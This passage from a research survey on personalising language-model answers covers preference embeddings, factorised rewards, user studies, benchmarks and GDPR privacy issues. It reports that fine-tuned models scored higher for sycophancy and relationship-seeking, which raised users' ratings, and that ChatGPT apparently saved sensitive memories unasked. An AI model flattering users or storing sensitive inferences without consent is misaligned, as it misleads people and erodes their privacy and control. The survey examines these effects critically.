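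With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Kirk and colleagues used, each person needs ten lists of 4,096 numbers, or 40,960 in total. They used a smaller version, in which each person's embedding is a mixture of K shared components and only the K mixing weights are personal. Li and colleagues tried K = 10 and K = 100. In both versions, a newcomer gets a personal embedding only after more training. Deleting that embedding returns the person to u₀, but it doesn't undo the changes their comparisons made to the shared weights.

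Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoid training an embedding for every person. They train a shared network, the encoder, that reads somebody's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution q over possible tastes z. The reward model then scores answers using the prompt and z. Training maximises

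average of log P(A preferred to B | x, z) − KL( q(z | the person's comparisons), p(z) )

The first term is high when the inferred tastes explain the person's choices. The second penalises q for departing from p(z), the distribution assumed for someone who has made no choices yet, so q should stay broad when there is little evidence. The system needs no extra training for new people, because the encoder can process their comparisons directly. It represents a person with no comparisons as a range of possible readers, but still has to choose a value of z to write an answer.

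As in any Bradley–Terry model, comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Poddar and colleagues found that when one model serves many people, the learned scores can therefore be on very different scales for different users. Reinforcement learning would then give more weight to some people's preferences than to others'. They add a step that puts the scores on a bounded, comparable scale.

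### Updating a profile after three choices

Shenfeld and colleagues use a simpler representation. They write a person's reward as a weighted sum of scores that everyone shares:

r(x, y) = λ₁ φ₁(x, y) + λ₂ φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y)

Each φ scores an answer on one dimension, and the λs are the person's weights on those dimensions. Once training has fixed the φs, fitting a new person's weights is ordinary logistic regression.

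As an example, take just two dimensions and the four p-value answers from earlier. An answer scores 1 for brevity if it is short and 0 if it is long. It scores 1 for expertise if it is written for experts and 0 if it is introductory. The statistician's weights start at zero, and after each choice the system finds the weights that minimise

−sum of log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) + ½ ( λ₁² + λ₂² )

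The last term keeps the weights small while there is little evidence.

| Latest choice | Weight on brevity | Weight on expertise |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| Short expert over short introductory | 0 | 0.40 |
| Short expert over long expert | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Long expert over short introductory | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The third choice is the most informative because it forces a trade-off. The statistician gave up brevity to get expertise, so the weight on brevity falls even though nothing in the choice suggests a dislike of short answers. The system would now predict a 69% chance that the statistician prefers the short expert answer to the long introductory one. Without the last term of the formula, the weights would grow without limit, because some weights predict all three choices correctly and scaling them up always improves the fit. The empty summaries in P-DPO's test had the same cause.

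A new user also starts with weights of zero, so every answer gets the same reward, and the reward doesn't move the model away from its default.

After three choices these weights are still very uncertain. By the usual approximation, the weight on brevity has a standard deviation of about 0.83, far larger than the weight itself, so there is little evidence of whether the statistician likes short answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) objects that existing methods of this kind store each person's weights as single values, with no measure of certainty. Under such a method, a weight of 0.11 would have the same effect after three choices as after 300.

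Shenfeld and colleagues use the uncertainty to decide what to ask next. They look for the pair of answers whose predicted difference in reward is least certain, which in the example would be the short expert answer and the long introductory one. A newcomer can therefore answer fewer questions than if the system chose them at random.

In the real method, the φs have no names. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 read the highest- and lowest-scoring answers on each dimension and suggest a label, such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". A user could understand a slider with that label, but the label is a guess about what the scores measure. The labels are also uncertain because the model would fit the data equally well if the dimensions were mixed together and the weights changed to match.

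### Changing the answer

Written profiles and embeddings change an answer by changing the model's input. The factorised reward only scores answers, so a separate step has to use those scores to change what the user sees. In one test, Shenfeld and colleagues had a GPT-4 model write several drafts and then picked the one with the highest personal reward. This works even with a model whose weights the developer can't access. But writing eight drafts takes about eight times as much computation as writing one, and the method can't pick a two-line expert definition if none of the drafts is one.

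Kleine Buening and colleagues change the model's weights directly, without storing a separate profile. After the user replies to an answer, their method shows the model the original prompt again, this time together with the reply. It then recalculates the probability of each token in the answer the model had already given. The training signal for each token is

log[ P(token | prompt, reply, earlier tokens) / P(token | prompt, earlier tokens) ]

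Suppose the nurse gets a definition containing the word "supremum" and replies "simpler, please". If the word's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.002 once the model has the reply, the signal is the log of the ratio, ln(0.1), or about −2.3. Training then makes the word less likely in future answers to similar prompts. A word whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.15 has a signal of about 1.1 and becomes more likely. The signal shows which parts of the answer the reply is about, whereas a rating applies to the whole answer. In the paper's examples, replies that changed the subject produced signals close to zero.

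The method fits one person only if that person has their own copy of the changed weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained shared models on 14,000 logged conversations, which improved most benchmark results. This gives everyone a better default, but it pools replies from many people with different tastes, just as training on ratings does. The tests of adapting to individual tastes used simulated users. The researchers also warn that the method doesn't distinguish a harmless request from an attempt to train the model into unsafe behaviour.

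The table compares the costs of the four approaches.

| Approach | Stored for each person | Extra work for each answer | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile (Chen and colleagues) | About 50 to 320 tokens of text | Reading the profile | Edit or delete the text |
| Embedding (Li and colleagues) | K weights, or tens of thousands of numbers | Reading ten extra tokens | Switch to the generic user |
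| Choosing among drafts (Shenfeld and colleagues) | J weights | Writing and scoring several drafts | Set the weights to zero |
| Personal model weights (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | A set of changed weights | Loading the person's weights | Restore an earlier copy |

For an ordinary chat product, the written profile seems the best starting point. It is the only one of the four approaches that the nurse could check without help, and it can still be used with a new model. The others make more sense where people give many ratings, or where their tastes are hard to put into words.

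### Keeping the facts the same

A personal profile should change how a model explains something, but not whether its answers are correct. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TriAlign*, using a small Qwen model and fictional users from different social groups. They compared the model's accuracy on objective questions with and without each user's preferred style in the prompt.

Stating the style reduced accuracy from 48% to 33% on competition mathematics and from 46% to 32% on a test of social stereotypes. Accuracy fell only from 77% to 75% on a broad test of knowledge, and it rose from 67% to 73% on questions about common misconceptions. So asking for a style can greatly reduce accuracy on some tests, at least for a small model. The mathematics figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems.

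One safeguard is to write the answer without any information about the user and then adjust its style. In the mathematics test, this kept accuracy at 48%, but the share of style requirements met fell from 69% to 18%. The rewriting preserved the facts mainly because it changed little of the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues instead train the model to do both at once. Eight simulated users from different groups put the same question to the model. It answers each of them separately, receives feedback on where the answers disagree, and revises them over as many as four rounds. Each answer then earns a reward of

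correctness + a × (fit to the requested style) − b × | correctness − average correctness of the eight answers |

The last term penalises differences between groups. If all eight answers are correct, each scores 1 before style is considered. If only one is correct and b is 0.5, that one scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.875, or about 0.56. A correct answer therefore scores higher when every group gets one than when only one group does. The full objective also gives extra weight to the groups that do worst.

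After this training, the model got 47% of the mathematics right and met 70% of the style requirements when the style was stated, which is much better than the original model on accuracy and no worse on style. However, GPT-4o decided what style each invented user wanted partly from their demographic profile, so the training could teach stereotypes about taste while it equalises accuracy. Testing with questions that have one correct answer also doesn't reveal whether an explanation has lost something important, such as the warning against misreading p-values.

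### When today's request should win

Under OpenAI's rule, an inferred preference can't override a user's explicit instruction. That settles the clearest conflict, but it is harder to decide how much of a profile an instruction should override. If the statistician usually gets short expert answers and asks for "a detailed explanation", the answer should be longer but should probably stay at the same technical level. A request for an explanation "for my ten-year-old" should change the level too, but only for that answer.

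Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, argue that in existing systems an explicit instruction often removes far more of the personal style than it needs to, which they call personalisation collapse. They asked models to write news headlines, titles of academic papers and rephrased tweets in the style of particular people while also being warm, critical, concise or elaborative.

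The proposed remedy, PsPLUG, summarises a person's history in words, converts the summary into a list of numbers, and places a version of that list in front of the prompt. The main model's weights stay fixed. Training uses text the person wrote as the preferred example and, as the rejected example, text the model wrote by following the style instruction without any information about the person. This is meant to make the numbers capture the parts of the person's manner that the requested style doesn't account for. A strength setting multiplies the personal part, so a setting of 0 removes its effect and a setting above 1 exaggerates the person's habits.

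The evidence for collapse is less clear than it looks. Song and colleagues measured how many words the models' texts shared with texts people had written. On academic titles, a model with no personal information, and so no personalisation to lose, scored 0.43 without a style instruction and 0.21 when told to be elaborative. Real titles are rarely elaborate, so following the instruction made the model's titles less like them. PsPLUG's score fell less under the same instruction, from 0.46 to 0.35, but this may be because it kept more of the person's manner or because it followed the instruction less closely.

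Song and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap can't separate style from personalisation, and they also asked people and a language model to judge the rephrased tweets. Both rated PsPLUG highest for following each of the four styles. This makes failure to follow instructions a less likely explanation, although titles and tweets are different tasks, and the four fixed instructions are far simpler than what people type.

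The strength setting may affect too much at once for the statistician's request, because lowering it would allow a longer answer but also weaken the preference for expert vocabulary. A factorised reward could lower the weight on brevity alone, if one of its dimensions measures brevity. With a written profile, the model has to infer that "detailed" contradicts "short" but not "expert".

A stored preference can also be wrong for a task even when no instruction contradicts it. The statistician who wants expert answers about p-values may need introductory ones about kidney disease. In the example with three choices, the system would give expertise the same weight for both subjects. It could learn separate dimensions for statistical and medical expertise, but only from people who had rated answers on both.

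Chen and colleagues tried writing a new profile for each prompt. GPT-4o then preferred the answers to the default 66% of the time, up from 64%, a difference well within the margin of error, while the profiles doubled in length. They conclude that stable tastes account for most of the benefit. But each of their simulated readers had the same educational level in every scientific topic, so the test had little chance of showing that the right depth varies by subject. A written profile can give a different level for each subject, such as "expert in statistics, beginner in medicine".

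Tastes also change. Suppose a student has made 200 choices in favour of long explanations, passes the exam, and now wants short ones. A system that counts every choice equally would need about 200 new choices to balance the old ones. If it discounted all earlier choices by 5% each time a new one arrived, the new choices would outweigh the old after 14. But the combined weight of all the choices would never exceed that of 20 undiscounted ones, so the system would remain rather uncertain even about tastes that hadn't changed.

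Methods that keep training on recent messages also give less weight to older ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model soon reversed its behaviour. In another test, they introduced three compatible preferences one after another, and the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. Real changes in preference are often less obvious. A student who has passed an exam may stop reading the second half of each answer without sending a follow-up message that the model could learn from.

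A developer can attach a date and a reason to each entry in a written profile. If an entry reads "Wants long explanations, exam on 12 June", the model has a reason to stop giving long explanations on 13 June, and the student can delete the entry sooner.

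## How much people gain from personalised answers

These systems cost money to build and run, so it matters how much better people find their answers. In a blind test by Kirk and colleagues, people only slightly preferred a model trained on their own ratings to one trained on everybody's. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates people's tastes from Chatbot Arena votes and predicts a considerable gain from knowing the user. Much of the difference between these results comes from how well each system captured its users' tastes and how many answers it could choose from.

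### A blind test with 530 people

In 2025, 530 people from 52 countries compared four models, two years after rating answers for the PRISM dataset. The generic model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The pooled model was the same Llama fine-tuned on all the PRISM ratings. The individual model used P-DPO, with an embedding for each participant. The profile model was a Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a description of the participant in its prompt.

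Each participant completed four rounds: one on any subject, one on something that reflected their values, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw one answer from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first choices | Odds of first choice, relative to generic | The same odds, adjusted for length | Rating, relative to generic |
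|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.14 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.02 | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Profile | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.98 | −3.6 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the pooled model, which had no information about the person, achieved three quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings. The remaining difference was about 1.5 points out of 100, which was statistically significant. The individual model's advantage over the pooled one was borderline significant in the first choices and not significant in which model people ranked first. In head-to-head comparisons based on the rankings, the individual model beat the generic one 59% of the time and the pooled one 51% of the time. Participants also stated the most they would pay for a hypothetical weekly subscription to each model. They would pay 43 cents more for the individual model than for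 the generic one, and 33 cents more for the pooled one, so personalisation added about 10 cents a week.

The small gap probably has more to do with a shortage of data than with outdated preferences. PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person, and when participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences.

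The profile model did worse than the generic one, although it had the most explicit information about the participant. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models.

Participants also chose the answer that felt most personalised to them. Compared with the generic model's answer, the odds of being chosen were 1.5 times as high for the pooled model's answer but only 0.8 times as high for the profile model's. In 79% of rounds, participants chose their favourite answer as the most personalised. They may call an answer personal largely because they like it, so a user's impression of being understood is weak evidence that a system has learned anything about them.

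### Why people preferred the fine-tuned models

The first answers from the two fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters (about 60 words), against 306 (about 50 words) for the generic model and 262 (about 45 words) for the profile model. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that people would choose an answer. At that rate, an extra 49 characters would multiply the odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's advantage. The profile model's answers were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which predicts an odds ratio of 0.82, and the observed ratio was 0.80.

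After adjustment for length, the pooled model had no measurable advantage in first choices, and the individual model had a small one (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.29). Both models still had higher ratings, by 2.5 and 3.3 points respectively, but length is harder to adjust for over a whole conversation because people may talk longer to a model they already like.

Kirk and colleagues take the individual model's remaining advantage as a sign that its embeddings capture preferences beyond length. That may be right, but the adjustment for length assumes that extra text has the same effect on everyone. If the individual model had learned to write longer answers for people who like them and shorter ones for everyone else, its advantage would remain after the adjustment even though it came entirely from length.

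OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the conversations for other traits on scales from 1 to 10. Compared with the other two models, the fine-tuned ones scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy (excessive agreement and unearned flattery), 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher for specificity. People's ratings of the conversations rose with each trait, by 4.9 points per point of specificity, 2.2 per point of sycophancy and 1.1 per point of relationship-seeking.

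Multiplying these figures gives a rough breakdown of the fine-tuned models' average lead of 6.9 rating points over the other two. Specificity accounts for about 2.2 points, length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These shares are approximate because they are based on correlations. About a quarter of the lead is associated with sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which people rate highly in a short test but which may serve them badly over months.

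### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

After the experiment, participants rated six ways of personalising a model. For each, they said how far they agreed that it would make the model more useful, feel comfortable and leave them in control. The table shows the average of the three answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the model would learn from | Type | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
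| Instructions the person has written | Active | 76 |
| The person's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| All previous conversations | Passive | 64 |
| Age, gender, education and similar facts | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | Passive | 36 |

Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. Much of that gap comes from the methods in the last two rows, which few people would expect an ordinary chatbot to use. Learning from previous conversations, which memory features already do, scored only about 10 points below the active average. People rated it 71 for usefulness but 58 for control, so a page where users can read and correct what the model has stored would address their main reservation. The participants had just spent most of an hour rating answers for pay, which may have made giving ratings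 seem more natural to them than it would to the nurse with a trial report to read.

### Estimating tastes from Arena votes

Chatbot Arena offers far more judgements than any experiment, but it seldom records which votes came from the same person. Fradkin and colleagues used 115,396 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much tastes vary without identifying anyone's. Their model gives every answer a utility for a particular user and prompt:

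V = b · style + c · model traits + δ − w × L(accuracy) + a small bonus for appearing on the right

Style consists of thirteen features, including length, tables, emoji, links and hedging. The model traits are a benchmark score, the amount of text the chat model can take in, and whether it reasons at length before answering. Each of the 105 chat models also has its own constant, δ. A language model scores each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. L is a penalty that grows as this score falls, and w is how much the user cares about accuracy.

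The weights b, c and w vary with both the prompt and the user. For example, the weight on a table is

0.16 + a shift for this kind of prompt + this user's deviation

where the deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.78. A user who doesn't reject both answers picks A over B with probability σ(V_A − V_B), as in a reward model. The difference is that this equation has a term for the person.

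Votes that can't be traced to individuals can still be used to estimate how much people's tastes differ, though not to tell which user has which taste. For example, if links strongly divide users, a small advantage in accuracy should sway fewer votes when only one of the two answers contains a link, because many voters will already strongly prefer the answer with or without the link.

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across users | Users who prefer less of it, or none |
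|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |

The last column follows from the other two. For tables, zero lies 0.16 / 0.78, or about 0.2 standard deviations, below the average, and 42% of a bell curve lies below that point. A user with average tastes prefers the answer with a table 54% of the time, but users are split almost evenly between those who like tables and those who don't. Users differ even more over links, where the standard deviation is 1.5.

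Accuracy mattered most overall. In 73% of cases, a user with average tastes picks an answer that scores 7 for accuracy over one in the same style that scores 3. The figure falls to 57% when the choice is between an answer with a perfect score and one that scores 7. An answer one standard deviation longer (very roughly three times as long) wins 60% of the time.

The 9% figure assumes that utility either always rises or always falls with length, as in the simulation where P-DPO wrote empty summaries. Someone who wants 150 words and dislikes both 50 and 800 fits neither case, so the figure doesn't mean that the other 91% find answers too short. The estimate also holds accuracy and formatting fixed and applies to the average prompt.

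### What knowing the user could add

Fradkin and colleagues then collected answers from ten chat models to 4,916 Arena prompts and used the equation to predict how much users would like different ways of choosing among them. They compared each way with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

| Method | What the system knows | Predicted wins against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
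| Choose the best of ten answers | The prompt | 54% |
| Choose the best of ten answers | The prompt and the user's exact tastes | 65% |
| Choose the best of ten answers | The prompt and 40 earlier comparisons by the user | 60% |
| Choose one model before it answers | The prompt and 40 earlier comparisons by the user | 54% |
| Steer Gemini with written instructions | The user's exact tastes | 68% |

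Simulated users made these choices. Each user is a set of tastes drawn at random from the estimated spread, rather than a language model playing a person. The equation calculates how much that user would like each answer.

When the system knows a user's exact tastes, 69% of the utility gained by choosing among the ten answers comes from knowing the user. After ten comparisons, the system closes 29% of the gap between knowing only the prompt and knowing the user's exact tastes, and after 40 it closes 58%. The variety of models matters less than one might expect, since choosing the best of ten Gemini answers for each user wins 61% of the time.

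To steer Gemini, the researchers turned each user's strongest tastes into at most four instructions, such as "Do not include links or URLs". They tested this with 100 simulated users and 100 prompts. The steered answers suited only the users they were written for. Judged by the average user's tastes, they won 49% of the time against Gemini's unsteered answers.

The 68% figure is partly circular, because the instructions and the scores were based on the same tastes. If the equation overestimates how much users care about links, it will also overestimate the value of adding or removing them. Links accounted for 42% of the gain over a fresh unsteered answer, and the equation counts a link whether or not it works. If links had no value, the steered answer would win 61% of the time.

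### Why the two estimates differ

The closest comparison in each study is between its personalised answers and its best unpersonalised ones. In the PRISM-X experiment, people preferred the individual model to the pooled one 51% of the time. In the Arena simulation, choosing by both prompt and user beat choosing by prompt alone 62% of the time.

| | Kirk and colleagues | Fradkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
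| Judges | 530 people | 1,000 simulated users |
| Knowledge of the user | About 46 ratings, two years old | Exact tastes |
| Answers to choose from | One | Ten |
| Models | Versions of Llama 3.1 | Ten models from nine companies |
| Tasks | Open chat, values, controversy, wellbeing | Mostly information, writing, practical advice and coding |
| Usual length | About 45 to 60 words for a first answer | About 600 words |
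| Unpersonalised standard | Llama fine-tuned on pooled ratings | Best answer for the average user |
| Wins for personalised answers | 51% | 62% |

The 62% figure assumes perfect knowledge of a person's tastes and ten finished answers to choose from, whereas the individual model had to infer those tastes from a few dozen ratings and then write a single answer. When Fradkin and colleagues removed both advantages, the predicted win rate against Gemini fell to 54%, compared with 50% for a system that had to choose a model from the prompt alone. That gain of four percentage points is much closer to what the experiment found.

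PRISM's 50-word limit also gave people little to disagree about. It left almost no room for a table, and ratings of such short answers are little help in working out whether somebody wants 100 words or 500. Arena users differ most over links, emoji and tables, and the average Arena answer is long enough to include all three.

The pooled model was also a demanding standard because it could adapt to the kind of prompt. If participants returned to the subjects they had discussed two years earlier, it may even have adapted somewhat to each of them. The Arena equation reduces each prompt to three numbers, so its estimated differences between users include the effects of anything else in a prompt that indicates what answer it calls for.

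The estimated spread of tastes across users may partly reflect changes in what each user wants from one request to the next. If everyone wanted emoji in the answers to half their requests, the votes would look the same as if half the users always wanted emoji and the others never did. A record of someone's earlier votes would be useless in the first case but very useful in the second. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these cases apart, and all their results assume that tastes persist. PRISM-X found stable preferences, but this is only limited reassurance because people had written about general qualities such as honesty, not about emoji.

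The steering result is the hardest to reconcile with the experiment. Steering needs only one answer, and with tastes learned from 40 comparisons it kept 63% of its predicted gain, whereas adding a profile to the prompt made answers less popular in PRISM-X. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is a far stronger model than the Llamas, and "Keep the answer short and to the point" is easier to follow than a description of someone's age, job and opinions. Participants in the *ExPerT* study were also more satisfied with answers written for their self-rated level of expertise, which supports using specific information. A few concrete instructions may well help people more than the profiles did, though how much more is uncertain until people judge the steered answers.

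### Language models as stand-ins for people

Most research on personalisation uses language models to simulate people, which avoids the cost of recruiting them. Kirk and colleagues tested this practice by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant, using the person's demographics, self-description and stated preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read and ranked the participant's four conversations. In another, it held its own conversations with the four models before giving its ranking.

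The table compares these rankings with the participants' own. Its first row shows how well people's 0-to-100 ratings agreed with the rankings they had just given, which measures their consistency.

| Source of the predicted ranking | Correct favourite | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |
| GPT-4o, from the participant's conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
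| GPT-4o, from its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% |

People ranked the individual model first in about 31% of cases. Naming it every time would therefore have done almost as well as GPT-4o did after its own conversations, and the detailed profile added very little.

The simulations were much better at predicting averages, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. In both versions, the estimated popularity of the four models correlated at 0.98 or higher with the human results. But the version given real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one. A simulation can therefore show correctly that fine-tuning helps and still get the value of personalisation wrong.

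Some of the errors came from the order in which the models were listed. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model listed as best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for people. Simulated users were also more sycophantic in conversation, averaging 3.4 on the 10-point scale, compared with 1.2 for people. When people became more sycophantic, the model they were talking to tended to do the same, but when simulated users did, it became less sycophantic. A developer who tested only with simulated users could miss flattery that builds up between a model and a person.

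GPT-4o is an old model, and giving it a written profile is a simple way to simulate a reader, so newer simulators may do better. The human benchmark is also generous, because it compares two judgements made within minutes of each other. But the results weaken the evidence for methods that were tested with language models playing readers, including the trained profiles and the updates from follow-up messages in the previous section. Those methods may have found answers that language models expect a certain kind of person to like, rather than answers that such people actually like.

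### A benchmark with invented preferences

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, avoid the problem of predicting real people by inventing preferences at random. Their benchmark, whose name stands for Arbitrary Preference Mapping, has ten traits that show in how users write, such as enthusiasm or anxiety, and ten properties of answers, such as being persuasive, elaborate or casual. A hidden table, C, links the two. In one run, enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers, and in the next they might want answers that avoid persuasion. If a lists a user's traits, then

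preferences = C × a
score = sum over properties of (preference × how strongly the answer has that property)

A language model rates how strongly an answer has each property, but random tables determine which properties the user likes, so the model's biases cancel out on average. For example, if it rates almost every answer 9 out of 10 for being elaborate, an answer written without any knowledge of the user gains 9 points as often as it loses 9, because half of the tables reward that property and half penalise it. Spohn and colleagues prove that the expected score of any unpersonalised model is zero.

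They also show why this precaution is necessary. When they told a Qwen model to write as though it knew the user well, without giving it any information about anyone, an ordinary judge raised its personalisation score from 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10. When properties were randomly rewarded or penalised, the same answers scored 5.4, close to the neutral 5.5. People in PRISM-X made much the same mistake as the ordinary judge when they found the pooled model personal.

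The most successful method on the benchmark was a small classifier that reads a user's earlier messages, predicts their strongest preference and adds a matching instruction to the prompt. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and two earlier messages per user, the personalised answers beat the unpersonalised ones in 64% of comparisons, excluding ties. Four messages raised this to 69%, and supplying the correct preference directly raised it to 74%, so the main difficulty with two messages was working out what the user wanted. The classifier also needed feedback from many people. Training it on 500 users instead of 4,000 lowered the rate to 55%.

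The APM version, which turned a user's messages into a prompt embedding, gained nothing, whereas P-DPO's learned embeddings did best in the experiment with people. P-DPO learns from a person's ratings, while the APM version infers its embedding from how they write. The classifier's instructions also lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions from 81% to about 71%.

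The benchmark is a fair test of whether a method can discover an unfamiliar preference, but its win rates don't estimate how much people would gain. A language model wrote the users' messages to display their traits, so the cues are probably clearer than those in most real messages. The random table also removes connections between traits and preferences that exist outside the benchmark. A statistician who writes "composite null" probably wants a deeper answer, but a method gets no credit here for inferring that.

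## Ethical limits on personalising style

A nurse who wants plain words and practical meaning has to ask for them whenever the default answer is abstract. If asking takes eight extra words in each of 20 questions a week, the nurse types more than 8,000 extra words a year. A former statistics student doesn't have to do this because the default already suits them.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that personalisation could reduce this burden, especially for people whom current models serve badly, such as speakers of less common dialects and people with disabilities that affect communication. They define it as making the probability of each word depend on the user, U, as well as on the text so far:

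P(next word | earlier words, U)

Personalisation adds U, the variable for the reader that ordinary training leaves out. Some of the burden remains, because somebody has to supply the information about the reader. Kirk and colleagues warn that the groups who most need a different answer may also have to do most of the unpaid work of giving feedback.

Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. A plainer answer for the nurse takes nothing away from the statistician, but the nurse might lose privacy or control, miss information, or develop habits that do harm later.

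### Inferences nobody agreed to

One objection to personalising style is that it threatens privacy. A system can't fit answers to a person without learning something about them, and if it learns by inference, it may store facts that the person never agreed to share. Suppose a nurse has dyslexia and has told nobody at work. After a month of questions on a shared hospital account, the system stores the entry "prefers short sentences and simple explanations", and a colleague sees it.

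*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT stores about people. Eighty users obtained their chat histories under their legal right of access and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the users. Judging by words such as "remember" or "store", users had asked ChatGPT to save only 84 of these (4%). GPT-4o labelled 52% of the memories as containing psychological information, such as a fear of failure, and 7% as containing health or other legally sensitive information.

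OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't remember sensitive information unless the user asks it to. But about 143 of the 2,050 memories (7%) were labelled sensitive, and users requested only 84 memories of any kind. If the labels are right, ChatGPT must have saved dozens of sensitive memories unasked. The labels are only a rough guide, since they matched those of human annotators 74% of the time on average.

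The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The definition, as quoted in *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?* by the ICO, the British regulator, lists "personal preferences" among those aspects. Inferring from the nurse's messages that they like simple explanations seems to fit this definition. Using a setting that the nurse chose probably doesn't, because the system predicts nothing. People have a right to object to profiling, according to *Automated Processing* by the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

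Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to special categories of data, including health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent. Schooling isn't a special category, so if the entry "prefers simple explanations" reveals that the nurse left school at 16, it is ordinary personal data. The same entry may be health data if it reveals dyslexia.

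In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian case about publishing officials' declarations of interests online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Court applied Article 9 of the GDPR to any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". The law firm Baker McKenzie takes the Court's rulings to mean that Article 9 applies whenever such a deduction is possible.

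A partner's name is far stronger evidence than a preference for simple explanations. Suppose 5% of users have dyslexia, and 80% of them prefer simple explanations, compared with 30% of everyone else. Knowing that a user has this preference then raises the probability that they have dyslexia from 5% to only 12%. But a profile has many entries. Suppose it also records requests for wide line spacing and for text suited to reading aloud, each four times as common among people with dyslexia as among other users. If the requests are independent evidence, the probability rises to 69%.

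On Baker McKenzie's reading of Article 9 of the GDPR, even the first entry in a style profile might require explicit consent, which would put ordinary style preferences under the same rules as medical records. A narrower reading would apply Article 9 only once the whole profile made it reasonably likely that sensitive information about the user would be deduced. It's unclear which reading a court would apply to a style profile.

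Developers can avoid much of this problem, because fitting style doesn't require facts about the person. A system can store "use short sentences" and leave out the reason. A reason is useful if it shows when a preference will expire, as an exam date does, but storing "because of dyslexia" adds health information to a style setting. Dash and colleagues also trained models to rewrite users' messages to reveal less. For example, "I have dyslexia, what is a p-value?" could become "What is a p-value? Use short sentences." More than 94% of their rewritten messages no longer tied the user to the sensitive information.

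This works less well if the system stores preferences in a model's weights. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model is itself personal data if someone can retrieve personal data from it, so even storing or sharing the model counts as processing. If a personal copy of a model were trained on the nurse's messages, it could carry the same legal duties as the messages, and the nurse couldn't delete a single sentence from it.

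*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) requires informed, revocable consent for using a profile, whether people supply it or a system infers it. But people may not notice how much more they share over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot had either no personal information, summaries of earlier sessions, or a summary of a survey they had filled in. When it had summaries of earlier sessions, the number of personal details people shared grew by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 when it had no personal information, yet they didn't report having more intimate conversations. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that consent given on the first day doesn't reliably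 show what people would accept by the fifth.

### Assumptions a person can't see

Suppose a nurse asks a model ten questions at the end of a night shift, with typing errors and missing words, and the model's answers the following week are shorter and simpler. The nurse didn't request this change and may conclude that the model has got worse or that the subject is simpler than it seemed. The autonomy objection is that people should be able to correct what a system assumes about them, which they can't do if they can't see the assumption.

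| Source of the style | What the nurse sees | How the nurse corrects it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated setting | An instruction the nurse wrote | Change the instruction | It stays on after the need has passed |
| Visible profile | An entry the system wrote | Edit or delete the entry | The nurse never looks, or can't tell what the entry does |
| Hidden inference | Only the answers | Ask for a different answer | The nurse doesn't know that anything is missing |

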